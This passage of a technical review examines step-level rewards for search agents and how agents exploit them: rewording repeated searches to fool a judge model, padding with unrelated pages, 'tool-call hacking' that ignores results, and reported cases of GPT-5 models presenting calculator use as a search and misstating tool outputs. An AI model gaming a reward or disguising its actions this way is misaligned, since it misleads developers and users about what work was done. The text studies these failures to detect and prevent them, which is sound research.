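Jin and colleagues' search bonus lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons, and larger bonuses did more harm. Its design helps to explain this. The bonus added 0.1 only to wrong attempts whose search results contained the correct answer, and the algorithm spread it over the whole attempt, including the mistaken reasoning. Jin and colleagues argue that agents already learn to write good queries from the answer reward, since a search that finds the answer usually leads to a correct response. That may be true of easy questions,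 but their experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from crediting the query alone, as Huang and colleagues did.

The large gain in *Process vs. Outcome Reward* is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the experiment changed the teacher, the algorithm and the reward together. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o explore many ways of answering each question, and scored each step by how often its continuations succeeded, with a deduction for length. Their seven-billion-parameter agent then learned to prefer the better step in 13,289 pairs, while the answer-only agent learned from its own attempts. With the same 5,000 or so questions, the step-level agent scored 34.5% and the answer-only agent 21.3%. The untrained model scored 22.0%, so answer-only training had not helped at that size, though with 10,000 questions it raised the score to 32.0%. Imitating GPT-4o's preferred steps gave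 only 23.9%, so learning from comparisons between steps did improve the result.

Weak answer-only baselines may inflate other gains too. Xu, Lu and colleagues raised the accuracy of an agent trained with answer-only rewards from 40.3% to 42.2% only by removing the instruction to reason before each search. Rewarding word overlap instead of exact matches lowered accuracy to 39.1%, because the agent learned to withhold its answer, which scored no worse than a wrong one. Deducting 0.1 from the reward for giving no answer and another 0.1 for not searching raised accuracy by 3.8 points to 42.9%, an increase about as large as many of the gains reported for step-level rewards.

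The accuracy of the step signal also matters. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the map of linked facts behind their reward, mild errors did little harm, but heavier ones lowered accuracy, especially errors in the answer itself. The best weight for the signal can also depend on the model. In *OASES* (2026), which trains an agent to evaluate its searches as well as make them, the best weight for the step reward was 0.6 with a seven-billion-parameter model and 0.2 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Studies that use the same weight for different models could therefore disagree about whether the same reward helps.

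Step-level credit should help more on harder questions, because it is more common for every attempt at them to fail, and *ARBOR* (2026) argues that step-level rewards matter most when every attempt has the same outcome. On long research tasks, removing the step-level part of the advantage in *Dr.Credit* (2026) lowered the average score by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues' agents mostly needed two or three searches, so knowing which search had helped was less useful.

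Huang and colleagues also avoided the corpus problem by building their questions from passages in the collection that their agents searched. However, of the 1,200 held-out questions they used to measure evidence coverage, 225 relied entirely on evidence that had also appeared in training, and another 282 relied on it partly. Both agents had seen the same training questions, but only one had been rewarded for retrieving those passages, which may have inflated the improvement in coverage.

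### A comparison that could decide the matter

The most informative experiment would train the same model with three different rewards: one for the answer only, one that adds credit for the queries that found required evidence, and one that shuffles this added credit among attempts. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) recommends shuffling because step-level credit can help just by reaching more of the agent's turns, even if it doesn't identify the useful ones. The paper argues that this effect matters more when success depends on many turns. Shuffling removed most of the gain in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but their agents had at most four turns.

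Every question would need evidence that the agent can find. Using one set of moderately hard questions and another that the starting agent almost always fails would show whether difficulty explains the disagreement. The researchers should put the same effort into choosing a learning rate for each condition. They should also compare accuracy at equal numbers of searches, since a reward may raise accuracy merely by lengthening the search. Repeating the experiment from a model that already searches deeply would test the effect of initial search behavior.

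Repeated runs are the main expense. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, roughly what Jayadas and colleagues found, each condition needs about 16 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Testing three conditions on two sets of questions would then require 96 runs, about as many as the roughly 100 in Zhao and colleagues' whole study.

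## Shortcuts that earn the reward without the intended work

A step-level reward works well as long as useful searching is the easiest way to earn it. If the agent finds an easier way by chance, the algorithm will reinforce it, even if the agent doesn't understand the reward.

### When a bonus changes the best behaviour

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the danger with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and the goal is worth 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so riding forward and back earns 1 point. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so it always does better by putting off the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal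 but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a remedy in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation a number, its potential, and rewards only changes in that number:

bonus = γ × potential after the step − potential before the step

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal and γ is 1, a move forward earns 3 extra points and a move back loses 3. The round trip earns no bonus overall and loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the same behaviours are best with or without such a bonus. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping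 in Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus also preserves the ranking of all other behaviours. This matters because trained agents rarely reach the best possible behaviour.

For a search agent, the potential could be the share of the required evidence found so far. Suppose a question requires two pages, γ is 1, and the agent finds one page with each of two searches:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus |
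|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Second search | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Final answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The bonuses add up to zero because the deduction in the last row brings the potential back to zero when the attempt ends. An attempt that found only one page would also net zero, gaining 0.5 and then losing 0.5. The bonuses therefore change when the agent receives credit but not how much it receives in total. Earlier credit can speed up learning if the algorithm treats each step separately.

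Potential-based shaping can't help an algorithm that scores each whole attempt with a single number, as in Singh and colleagues' training. Every attempt at a question starts from the same potential and ends at zero, so they all get the same total bonus, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. With this kind of credit assignment, any bonus that affects learning lacks the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

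### Why bonuses for coverage and new calls lack the guarantee

Designers of search rewards usually leave out the final deduction, so the attempt keeps whatever potential it ended with. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this leftover potential as the part that can change the best behaviour. Its method keeps the leftover anyway, because faster learning may be worth losing the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

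The whole-attempt bonus that Huang and colleagues tested, 0.25 times the final evidence coverage, also remains in the total reward when the attempt ends. It could favour a less accurate agent. For example, one agent might stop with two thirds of the evidence and answer correctly 90% of the time, while another collects all of it but answers correctly only 85% of the time because the extra text sometimes misleads it. If a correct answer earns 1, the first agent averages 0.90 + 0.17 = 1.07 and the second 0.85 + 0.25 = 1.10. Deducting the bonus at the end would return the averages to 0.90 and 0.85.

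The same objection applies to a bonus for new calls. This bonus is also easier to earn than a reward for coverage, because coverage rises only when the agent finds required evidence, while almost any call it hasn't already made counts as new. The table compares two agents under the Fathom reward. Both make only new calls and follow the required layout.

| Agent | Chance of being right | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
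|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 searches and 2 page queries | 60% | 1.10 | 0.175 | 0.73 |
| 8 searches and 16 page queries | 50% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The longer search is right less often but earns more on average, and it would still earn more if it were right only 39% of the time. The rule that a wrong attempt can't outscore a correct one applies only to single attempts, so a less accurate way of searching can still earn more over many attempts. GRPO learns from comparisons within groups, so the average reward is only a rough guide to what the agent would learn, but the incentive favors the less accurate search.

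Answer-probability rewards come closer to the theory. The potential in IGPO is in effect the log probability of the correct answer, so an agent can't build up credit by repeatedly lowering and raising it. However, IGPO doesn't subtract the final potential at the end of an episode, and its potential changes during training because it comes from the model being trained. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) explains that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, and treats reward normalisation as a separate threat to such guarantees. IGPO normalises its gains by standardising them.

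Novelty bonuses add another complication because whether a page is new depends on everything the agent has done before. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends shaping to such bonuses. The main obstacle is still that the agent can influence how an attempt ends, and the method has to cancel the leftover term to restore the guarantee. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) mentions the alternative of reducing the bonus's weight until it reaches zero. Qin and colleagues phased out their reward for tool calls in this way, but their agent still searched heavily after the reward had ended.

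A bonus without the guarantee can still help. Huang and colleagues' coverage bonus raised accuracy even when it was given to the whole attempt. But the designer has to measure the effect, and the training curves may not show it. When Jin and colleagues raised the weight of their bonus for search results containing the answer, the agent's final performance fell, but the course of training hardly changed.

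### An endless supply of new pages

Suppose an agent in a maze earns a bonus for seeing things it couldn't predict. The bonus encourages it to explore until it finds a television showing random static. Every frame is unpredictable, so the agent can earn more by watching the screen than by looking for the exit. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and it affects any bonus that rewards all new observations. Wang's household agent had the opposite problem, because its bonus for accurate predictions led it to settle where nothing surprising happened.

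Many web pages are new to the agent but useless for its task. For example, an online calendar may have a separate address for every day of every year. Under the Fathom definitions, the first query to each address can count as exploration, and the agent could keep opening them without learning anything about *Titanic*.

The novelty caps limit how much the agent can gain this way. In a wrong attempt, page queries can add at most 0.2 to the reward, so the agent gains nothing from opening a seventeenth calendar page unless it also has redundant queries to offset. Rewards for evidence coverage avoid the problem more directly, because an irrelevant page contains none of the required evidence. If the reward is based on answer probability, irrelevant pages can still change the score slightly at random, which is one reason to ignore small gains, as *IG-Search* does.

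### Four shortcuts in search rewards

The formulas and labels in the Fathom reward appear to allow four ways to earn credit without doing the intended work. A Brown University lecture (2024) describes a similar problem with a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball. The robot must reach the ball to score, but it can collect the bonus without ever taking a shot.

| Shortcut | What it earns under the Fathom reward | Evidence |
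|---|---|---|
| Rewording an old search so that the judge calls it new | +0.025 instead of −0.025 in a wrong attempt, and a lower share of redundant calls in a correct one | Predicted |
| Opening unrelated pages | +0.0125 for each page in a wrong attempt, up to the cap | Predicted |
| "Checking" a claim on a copy of the same source | The same credit as a check in an independent source | Predicted |
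| Searching on after the answer is known | Nothing if the answer is right, but extra credit if it turns out to be wrong | Predicted for this reward, and observed under a related one |

Rewording is probably the easiest shortcut for an agent to discover, because agents already reword searches that fail. In Shi and colleagues' example, an agent kept rewording its searches about Luzerne County although its reward gave no credit for this. With a reward for novelty, the same habit could increase the agent's reward. If a correct attempt has four new searches and one repeat, disguising the repeat raises the reward from 0.9 to 1.1. A judge model that also compares the search results should catch some of these cases, but adding an irrelevant word to a search can change the results. The judge also has to allow rewording that is meant to improve a search.

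Fetching unrelated pages earns less reward per call but takes no skill. It also lowers the share of redundant calls in a correct attempt, as padding does. An agent that often fails would benefit most from this shortcut, because new pages earn credit only when the answer is wrong.

An agent could end up checking claims against copies of its first source even without a special incentive to prefer them. A search for the exact claim, such as "*Titanic* was directed by James Cameron", tends to return pages that use the same words, including copies of the page the agent has already read. Finding independent sources takes more effort and earns the agent no more reward, except through the answer reward in the rare cases where the first source was wrong and a second one would have exposed the mistake.

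The fourth shortcut is to keep searching after finding the answer, as insurance against being wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time gains only 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 on average from one more new search, but the search is still worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Long and colleagues saw this behaviour in the agent that made eight more searches after finding a release date. That agent earned credit for pursuing listed goals and was not penalised for repeats.

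Other designs have different shortcuts, such as the needlessly long queries that Liang and colleagues had to discourage. Singh and colleagues claim that their step-level reward mitigates reward hacking, and it may well reduce plain repetition. But none of the four shortcuts would make the label counts they report look worse.

### Tool calls that the agent ignores

An agent can also take shortcuts under an answer-only reward. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that it calls tool-call hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. In the film question, the agent might remember that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, run a search, ignore the results and answer from memory, leaving a trajectory that looks like research.

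They limit the term to tools that retrieve information. When an agent runs a program to do a calculation, the output is often the answer, and a mistake tends to show up as a wrong number or an error message. Search results affect the answer only through the agent's reasoning, so it is harder to tell whether the agent used them.

Ma and colleagues first check whether an agent relies on one tool whatever the question. They retrained an agent, DeepResearcher, with a reward for format and correct answers, and gave it a larger set of tools. For general questions, these were a web search, a browser for reading pages, and a tool for retrieving facts from a knowledge graph. The retrained agent, DeepResearcher+, sent 94.6% of its calls to the web search and 3.2% to the browser. They think that whichever tool earns reward early in training gets reinforced, and the agent gradually stops trying the others.

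This shows that the agent failed to learn different uses for its tools, but it doesn't prove tool-call hacking. An agent could rely on web search and still read the results carefully, and the short snippets may be enough for many questions. The new agent scored lower than the original DeepResearcher on five of seven question sets. On HotpotQA, it scored 50.3 for word overlap with the correct answer, against 52.8 for the original. It scored higher on the other two sets, including 2Wiki (61.2 against 59.7), another set of questions that link several facts. The losses suggest that the agent used the larger set of tools badly, but they don't show that it ignored what the tools returned.

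The second sign, which bears more directly on the definition, is that the agent's reasoning does not depend on its search results. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool result with the word "content" and left its structure in place, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else, as if it had read a real result. An agent trained with Ma and colleagues' method marked the result as unhelpful and switched to another tool.

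That is strong evidence about this step, because the blanked result contained nothing to find. Ma and colleagues say they saw the same contrast consistently, but they give only one example and no rates, so we can't tell how often DeepResearcher reasoned this way or how often it would then have answered wrongly.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports decorative tool use in ChatGPT, where GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classifies it as reward hacking. It had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, which covered four releases of the GPT-5 series, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers identified in ChatGPT conversations over that period.

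OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" as a deceptive behaviour. The name suggests that the model ran a calculation instead of a search that would have given it sources to cite.

The behaviour continued in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 by GPT-5.4. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 conversations, they had predicted a rate of 1.7. They attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated and real environments. A related behaviour, misstating tool outputs or inventing results, was more common, occurring in about 207 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. All these rates depend on labels assigned by another model, GPT-5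 Thinking.

A reward for using the browser could produce calculator hacking, since a trivial sum would earn it as easily as a real search. However, OpenAI's 2026 accounts don't describe the training reward behind the behaviour, so they don't establish this as the cause. They do show that an apparent search in a trajectory may not have been one. A step-level reward that only counted browser calls would have credited the calculations too.

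### Making the agent show what it used

To counter tool-call hacking, Ma and colleagues added rewards for using evidence. They had GPT-5 write example trajectories in the required format and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate them. They then applied GRPO with eight attempts per question and a three-part reward.

The first part depends on citations. Every item a tool returns has its own identifier. After each result, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the items it will use. A step earns +1 if the statement has the correct format, includes at least one identifier with a "yes" and none with a "no", and lists only identifiers that exist. Otherwise it earns −1. The attempt receives the average over its steps, so extra calls don't raise the score. An agent that answers without using a tool gets zero.

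This part checks only the form of the citations. An agent could mark every result as helpful, cite the first item and get full credit. The second part therefore tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. The training program picks one correctly cited step at random, alters the results and recalculates the model's probability of answering "yes":

- If the agent had said "yes", the program replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated subject. The reward is the fall in the probability of "yes".
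- If the agent had said "no", the program replaces one item with a snippet that another language model has written to look relevant. The reward is the rise in the probability of "yes".

Suppose the agent cites a page that names James Cameron, and the agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.2 when the page is replaced, the step earns 0.7. If the agent ignored the page, the probability would stay at 0.9 and the step would earn nothing. The test adds little computation because the program only recalculates one probability, without the agent writing a new response.

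The third part scores the final answer in two ways. Support is a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the cited evidence backs the answer. Correctness is a judge's comparison with the reference answer. A weight, α, combines them:

answer score = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (τ − average correctness)))

τ is a threshold, and κ sets how sharply the weight α changes around it. With κ = 10 and τ = 0.5, for example, α falls from 0.95 when the agent is right 20% of the time to 0.05 when it is right 80% of the time. So the agent first learns to give answers that match its evidence, and later to give correct ones. The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the format is invalid.

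The table gives the total for four attempts. It assumes that an agent earns 0.7 in the second part if it uses its evidence, and that the cited evidence does not support the answers from memory.

| Attempt | Early in training (α = 0.95) | Late in training (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, based on the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, based on a misleading page | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Right answer from memory, with decorative citations | 0.35 | 0.65 |
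| Right answer from memory, without any tool call | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Only the third part of the reward shifts towards correctness, so correctness never makes up more than a third of the total. Even late in training, a wrong answer based on evidence earns almost twice as much as a right answer given without searching. This makes sense for a designer who wants every answer to have a source, but it conflicts with Wu and colleagues' reward, which discourages searches for facts the model already knows.

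The reward also allows a subtler form of tool-call hacking. Altering the results affects only the probability of the verdict, not the reasoning or the answer that follows. An agent could learn to recognise relevant pages and cite them correctly while answering from memory, and it would earn full credit for support whenever a cited page happened to agree with its answer. This does little harm when the memory is correct, but it isn't the causal dependence that Ma and colleagues set out to enforce.

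### Results on HotpotQA and 2Wiki

Ma and colleagues trained the agent on questions from HotpotQA and 2Wiki and tested it on 512 other questions from each. Overlap measures the words the agent's answer shares with the correct answer, and the judge score is the grade a language model gives the agent's answer.

| Agent | HotpotQA, overlap | HotpotQA, judge | 2Wiki, overlap | 2Wiki, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
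| Search-R1 (base model) | 55.9 | 63.0 | 44.6 | 47.9 |
| DeepResearcher | 52.8 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 66.6 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 50.3 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 42.2 | 45.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 54.9 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 78.0 |

By the judge's grading, the agent answered about 54 more of the 512 questions on 2Wiki correctly than DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools. On HotpotQA it answered about 28 more correctly, but Search-R1 scored slightly higher than the agent on word overlap. Word overlap is the more independent measure because it doesn't use a judge's grade for correctness, which was part of the reward. On word overlap, the agent leads DeepResearcher+ by 4.6 points on HotpotQA and 7.1 on 2Wiki.

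Imitating GPT-5 was not enough, since the imitation-only agent scored far below the others. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new rewards from that of the GPT-5 examples. That would require another agent that started from the same imitation training and was then rewarded only for correct answers. Ma and colleagues' ablations provide some evidence that the new rewards matter. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed. Altering the evidence at two steps per attempt instead of one made training more stable and raised final performance.

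Adding a useless tool also lowered the agent's scores less than DeepResearcher's. When Ma and colleagues added a tool unrelated to the task, DeepResearcher's score on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while their agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9. On a second biomedical test, DeepResearcher lost 4.5 points and their agent lost 0.4. The smaller drops fit the method's purpose, because an agent that judges each result by its content should be able to abandon a tool that returns nothing relevant.

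### A reward for believing a planted snippet

The test of a "no" verdict has the side effect of rewarding credulous agents more than sceptical ones, because the planted snippet has to look relevant to the search but doesn't have to be true. Suppose the agent searches for the director of *Titanic*, gets nothing useful and gives "yes" a probability of 0.1. The program then plants a snippet saying that Steven Spielberg directed the film. If the agent believes this and the probability rises to 0.8, it earns 0.7. If it doubts the claim and the probability rises only to 0.2, it earns 0.1.

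The difference in total reward is 0.2 after averaging over the three parts. In the earlier example, a right answer late in training earns about 0.32 more than a wrong one with equally good citations. Believing the snippet can therefore add almost two thirds as much reward as getting the answer right, at least in attempts where the program tests a "no" verdict.

If "helpful" means relevant rather than true, an agent can reasonably mark a page that names a different director as helpful, and a careful one might then look for another source. The reward gives no credit for that search. It credits the agent for citing helpful evidence and, especially early in training, for giving an answer that the evidence supports. Only the correctness score discourages accepting false claims, and it never applies to the planted snippet. The program uses the altered result to calculate one probability and continues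 the attempt from the real results, so an agent that believed the snippet never loses reward for giving the wrong answer it would have led to.

The experiment with the useless tool doesn't test this weakness, because ignoring irrelevant text is different from doubting a plausible false claim. An agent on the open web will encounter both, and some of the false claims will be written to persuade.

Planting true passages would remove the direct incentive to accept false ones. HotpotQA and 2Wiki identify the documents that support each answer, so the training program could insert one. Penalising the agent for accepting false passages would be harder to justify, since it often can't tell from a single passage that the passage is false. A designer could instead let the attempt continue from the altered results and reward the agent if it consults another source and still reaches the correct answer.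 That would require new tool calls and a new response for every test, whereas the present method only recalculates a probability.

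## How to test a reward for unintended shortcuts

The shortcuts in the Fathom reward all depend on a gap between the judge model's labels and what the agent's calls achieve. A developer can look for this gap in a few hundred labelled calls before training, and then in the training curves and the finished agent.

### Auditing the judge

To audit the judge, people label a sample of tool calls and the developer compares their labels with the judge's. Random calls from the untrained agent include few difficult cases, so the sample also needs duplicates, which are reworded requests for information the agent has already found, and legitimate reformulations, which resemble an earlier search but have a good reason, usually that the first wording failed. For example, a search for "*Titanic* film director" after "who directed *Titanic*" is a duplicate if the first search named James Cameron, but a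 legitimate reformulation if it returned only pages about the ship.

Human labellers should see the same information as the judge model, but not its verdicts. If the two see different information, a disagreement may only mean that one knew more. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that call tools and interpret images, followed this rule. Three specialists each labelled 100 trajectories, using the same instructions, success criteria and records as the judge models.

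The audit should report two error rates: p, the share of duplicates that the judge labels new, and f, the share of legitimate reformulations that it labels redundant. Overall accuracy can be high even when both rates are high. Wu and colleagues checked 200 trajectories by hand and found that their test for needless searches was 98.3% accurate. But only about 5% of the searches in their runs were needless, so a test that never flagged any would have been about 95% accurate.

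In a wrong attempt below the novelty cap, a repeated search adds 0.025 if the judge labels it new and subtracts 0.025 if the judge labels it redundant. On average it earns:

0.025 × p − 0.025 × (1 − p) = 0.025 × (2p − 1)

On average, a repeat loses 0.01 when p is 0.3 and gains 0.01 when p is 0.7, so the reward encourages repetition once p exceeds one half. A legitimate reformulation earns 0.025 × (1 − 2f) on average, so the reward discourages rewording if f exceeds one half. The agent's incentive to choose a reformulation over a duplicate is the difference, 0.05 × (1 − p − f). When p is 0.3 and f is 0.2, that incentive is half what it would be with a perfect judge.

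In a correct attempt with T calls, of which a share ρ (below one half) is redundant, one more repeat changes the reward on average by:

(p + ρ − 1) / (T + 1)

In this case, repetition benefits the agent only if p exceeds 1 − ρ, which is 0.8 for an attempt with two redundant calls out of ten. If the agent answers correctly half the time, combining the two cases gives a threshold of about 0.69. The threshold is lowest on questions the agent nearly always gets wrong, so the audit should include many of these.

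Each kind of rewording needs its own sample for estimating p, because the agent can settle on the kind that the judge mislabels most often. Suppose the judge mislabels 20 of 200 duplicates, so that p is 0.1 overall. If 18 of those errors fall among 25 duplicates of one kind, p for that kind is 0.72, and an agent that adopts it gains from repeating itself. Two errors among ten duplicates are consistent with a true rate from 6% to 51%, while ten errors among 50 narrow the range to 11% to 33%.

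### Which weakness the agent finds first

A weakness in the judge matters only if the agent produces calls that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict which weakness an agent will exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judge model's verdict as the only reward. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted 14 known kinds of answer without real content, and how often the model produced each kind. They called the product of these two rates the exposure. The model almost never produced such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first taught it to do so at controlled rates.

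The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the kind it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified this kind in six runs, and the model's habits alone in two.

Higher accuracy did not make a judge safer. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was vulnerable in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was vulnerable in only one of three. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and an empty answer that the judge accepts gets about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy problems. The second stage of Fathom training probably had many hard questions after filtering.

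To apply this to a search agent, a developer could sample a few thousand searches and count each kind of duplicate. Exposure needs an adjustment for the Fathom reward, which penalises repeats that the judge recognises. Suppose one kind of rewording makes up 5% of searches and has a p of 0.3, while another makes up 0.5% and has a p of 0.9. The first has the higher exposure, but the second is more likely to spread because each use gains 0.02 on average, while each use of the first loses 0.01. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when one of their predictions failed. The judge accepted the predicted kind of answer 30% of the time, barely more than the model's ordinary answers (26%), and the model never adopted it.

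Fixing one weakness in the judge may only lead the agent to exploit another. In one experiment that blocked the kind of answer the model had exploited first in an earlier run, exploitation began just 10 or 20 training steps later with a different kind. A developer should therefore repeat the audit after each correction to the judge.

### How reliable judges are as rewards

Several research teams have compared the judges in their rewards with human labels, including two that work outside search-based question answering. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains agents that make several tool calls at once, and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives credit to individual reasoning steps.

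| Audit | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 200 trajectories | 98.3% on needless searches, 95.6% on missing ones |
| Wang, Xi and colleagues | 97 search rounds from successful attempts | 95.9% on whether a round was useful and well reasoned |
| Luo and colleagues | 67 claims from 10 trajectories | 91.0% on whether the evidence supports a claim, 94.0% on which source first does |
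| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | 664 judgements from 100 attempts | 89.3% on whether a requirement is met, 80.7% on which step met it |
| *ParaAgent* | 100 reference trajectories | 89% on quality, 83% on faithfulness, 81% on usefulness |

These figures are encouraging, but most of the samples are small or leave out the attempts that matter most here. Wang, Xi and colleagues sampled only successful attempts, but the Fathom reward gives credit for new calls only in failed attempts. The audit for *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* has the best sampling because it covers ten attempts from each of ten points in training, and an agent's calls change as it learns what the judge accepts.

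The overall figures also combine lenient and strict errors. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, reports them separately. Its judge disagreed with people on 148 individual criteria, being too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. A second judge, which looked at each screenshot separately, agreed with people less often, mainly because it was more lenient. Rewards based on isolated calls may have the same problem, since a judge may need the rest of the trajectory to recognise a repeat.

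Verification may be especially hard to label. In *ClawTrack* (2026), which grades the individual turns of agents on practical tasks, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.912 overall and 0.886 for verification. The difference is small, but *ClawTrack* plausibly attributes it to people disagreeing about how much checking is enough. The verification budget in the Fathom reward settles this with a fixed number, though the judge still has to decide which calls check the same claim.

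Random labelling errors do less harm than one might expect. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write programs, with a reward based on the share of tests each program passed. In some runs they reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of attempts. Reversing 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one point out of 100, although the true loss could be almost three points. Reversing a group's results reverses its advantages, so with a 20% error rate the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal size and still points in the right direction.

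Errors were more harmful when they affected only some attempts in a group, and a judge of individual calls would make errors closer to this kind. The best score was 0.900 without errors. At an error rate of 10%, it fell to 0.891 with whole groups reversed, 0.864 with individual attempts reversed, and 0.854 with individual test results reversed.

When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with judge models, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one. These are single runs, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made. Still, a model can learn despite random errors because they don't consistently favour any behaviour, but it can exploit a consistent error even if that error hardly affects the judge's overall accuracy.

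### What to plot during training

The total reward is a poor test for shortcuts because better answers and more credit for tool use can both raise it. Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time, and averages 1.0 on correct attempts and 0.2 on wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.52. If it learns to collect 0.45 on wrong attempts while its accuracy stays the same, the average rises to 0.67. Raising accuracy to 59% would have had the same effect on the average. The developer should therefore plot accuracy on held-out questions, the reward on correct attempts and the reward on wrong attempts as separate curves. If only the reward on wrong attempts rises for a long time, the agent is probably learning to get higher scores from the judge without getting better at the task.

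Measures that are not part of the reward are also useful, such as the share of required evidence found or the overlap between successive search results, which Zhao and colleagues used to compare trained agents. If the judge labels fewer and fewer calls redundant but the results overlap as much as before, the agent has probably learned to reword its searches.

*HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search within images, shows that accuracy can rise while search quality falls. On the hardest questions, training with an answer-only reward raised accuracy from 6.60% to 8.49%, but a separate score for search quality in correct attempts fell by 8.4%. The fall could partly be chance because so few attempts were correct, but accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement.

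A narrowing choice of tools can be another early sign. Ma and colleagues follow it with a measure that is 1 when the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 when it uses only one:

spread = −sum of (share × log share) / log(number of tools)

The spread is 0.22 for shares of 94.6%, 3.2% and 2.2%, which are close to those of the agent that relied on web search for almost everything. The spread fell during training with an answer-only reward and settled at an intermediate value with the paper's own method. The same formula works for the judge's labels. A low value doesn't prove anything is wrong, since one tool may be the best choice for most questions, but a sudden fall is a good reason to read some trajectories.

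### Tests on the finished agent

Each test in the table needs a comparison with an agent trained on answers alone, because that agent may also search needlessly or ignore the search results.

| Test | What changes | What to measure | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed results | Unrelated text replaces the results of a call labelled new | How often the final answer changes | More calls labelled new, but no more that affect the answer |
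| Planted errors | One source states a false fact, while independent sources stay correct | Checks of that fact, and correct final answers | More checks, but few extra corrections |
| Second judge | A different judge model, and people, label the same calls | The redundant share according to each | The gap between the judges grows during training |
| Equal budgets | The answer-only agent gets as many tokens and calls | Accuracy | The step-level reward's advantage disappears |
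| Setting sweep | One setting at a time, with new training for each value | The behaviour named by the setting | Length or accuracy changes, but that behaviour doesn't |
| No search needed | Questions the agent reliably answers without tools | Calls per question | The agent searches anyway |
| No answer | Questions with a false premise | Calls, and whether the agent points out the problem | The agent keeps searching up to the novelty caps |
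| Bait pages | The search engine offers trivial new pages and copies of known sources | The share of calls that go to them | A larger share than for the answer-only agent |

An agent's answer can vary between attempts even if its evidence stays the same. The test with removed results should therefore restart the agent several times from the same point, both with the real results and with the unrelated text. If the agent gives its original answer 94% of the time with the real results, a drop to 60% with the unrelated text means the call mattered, while a drop to 92% means it contributed little. The agent may search again to replace the missing information, so the developer should count the extra searches or block them. Ma and colleagues presented a blanked result as a single example, and this procedure would measure how often removing the results changes the answer.

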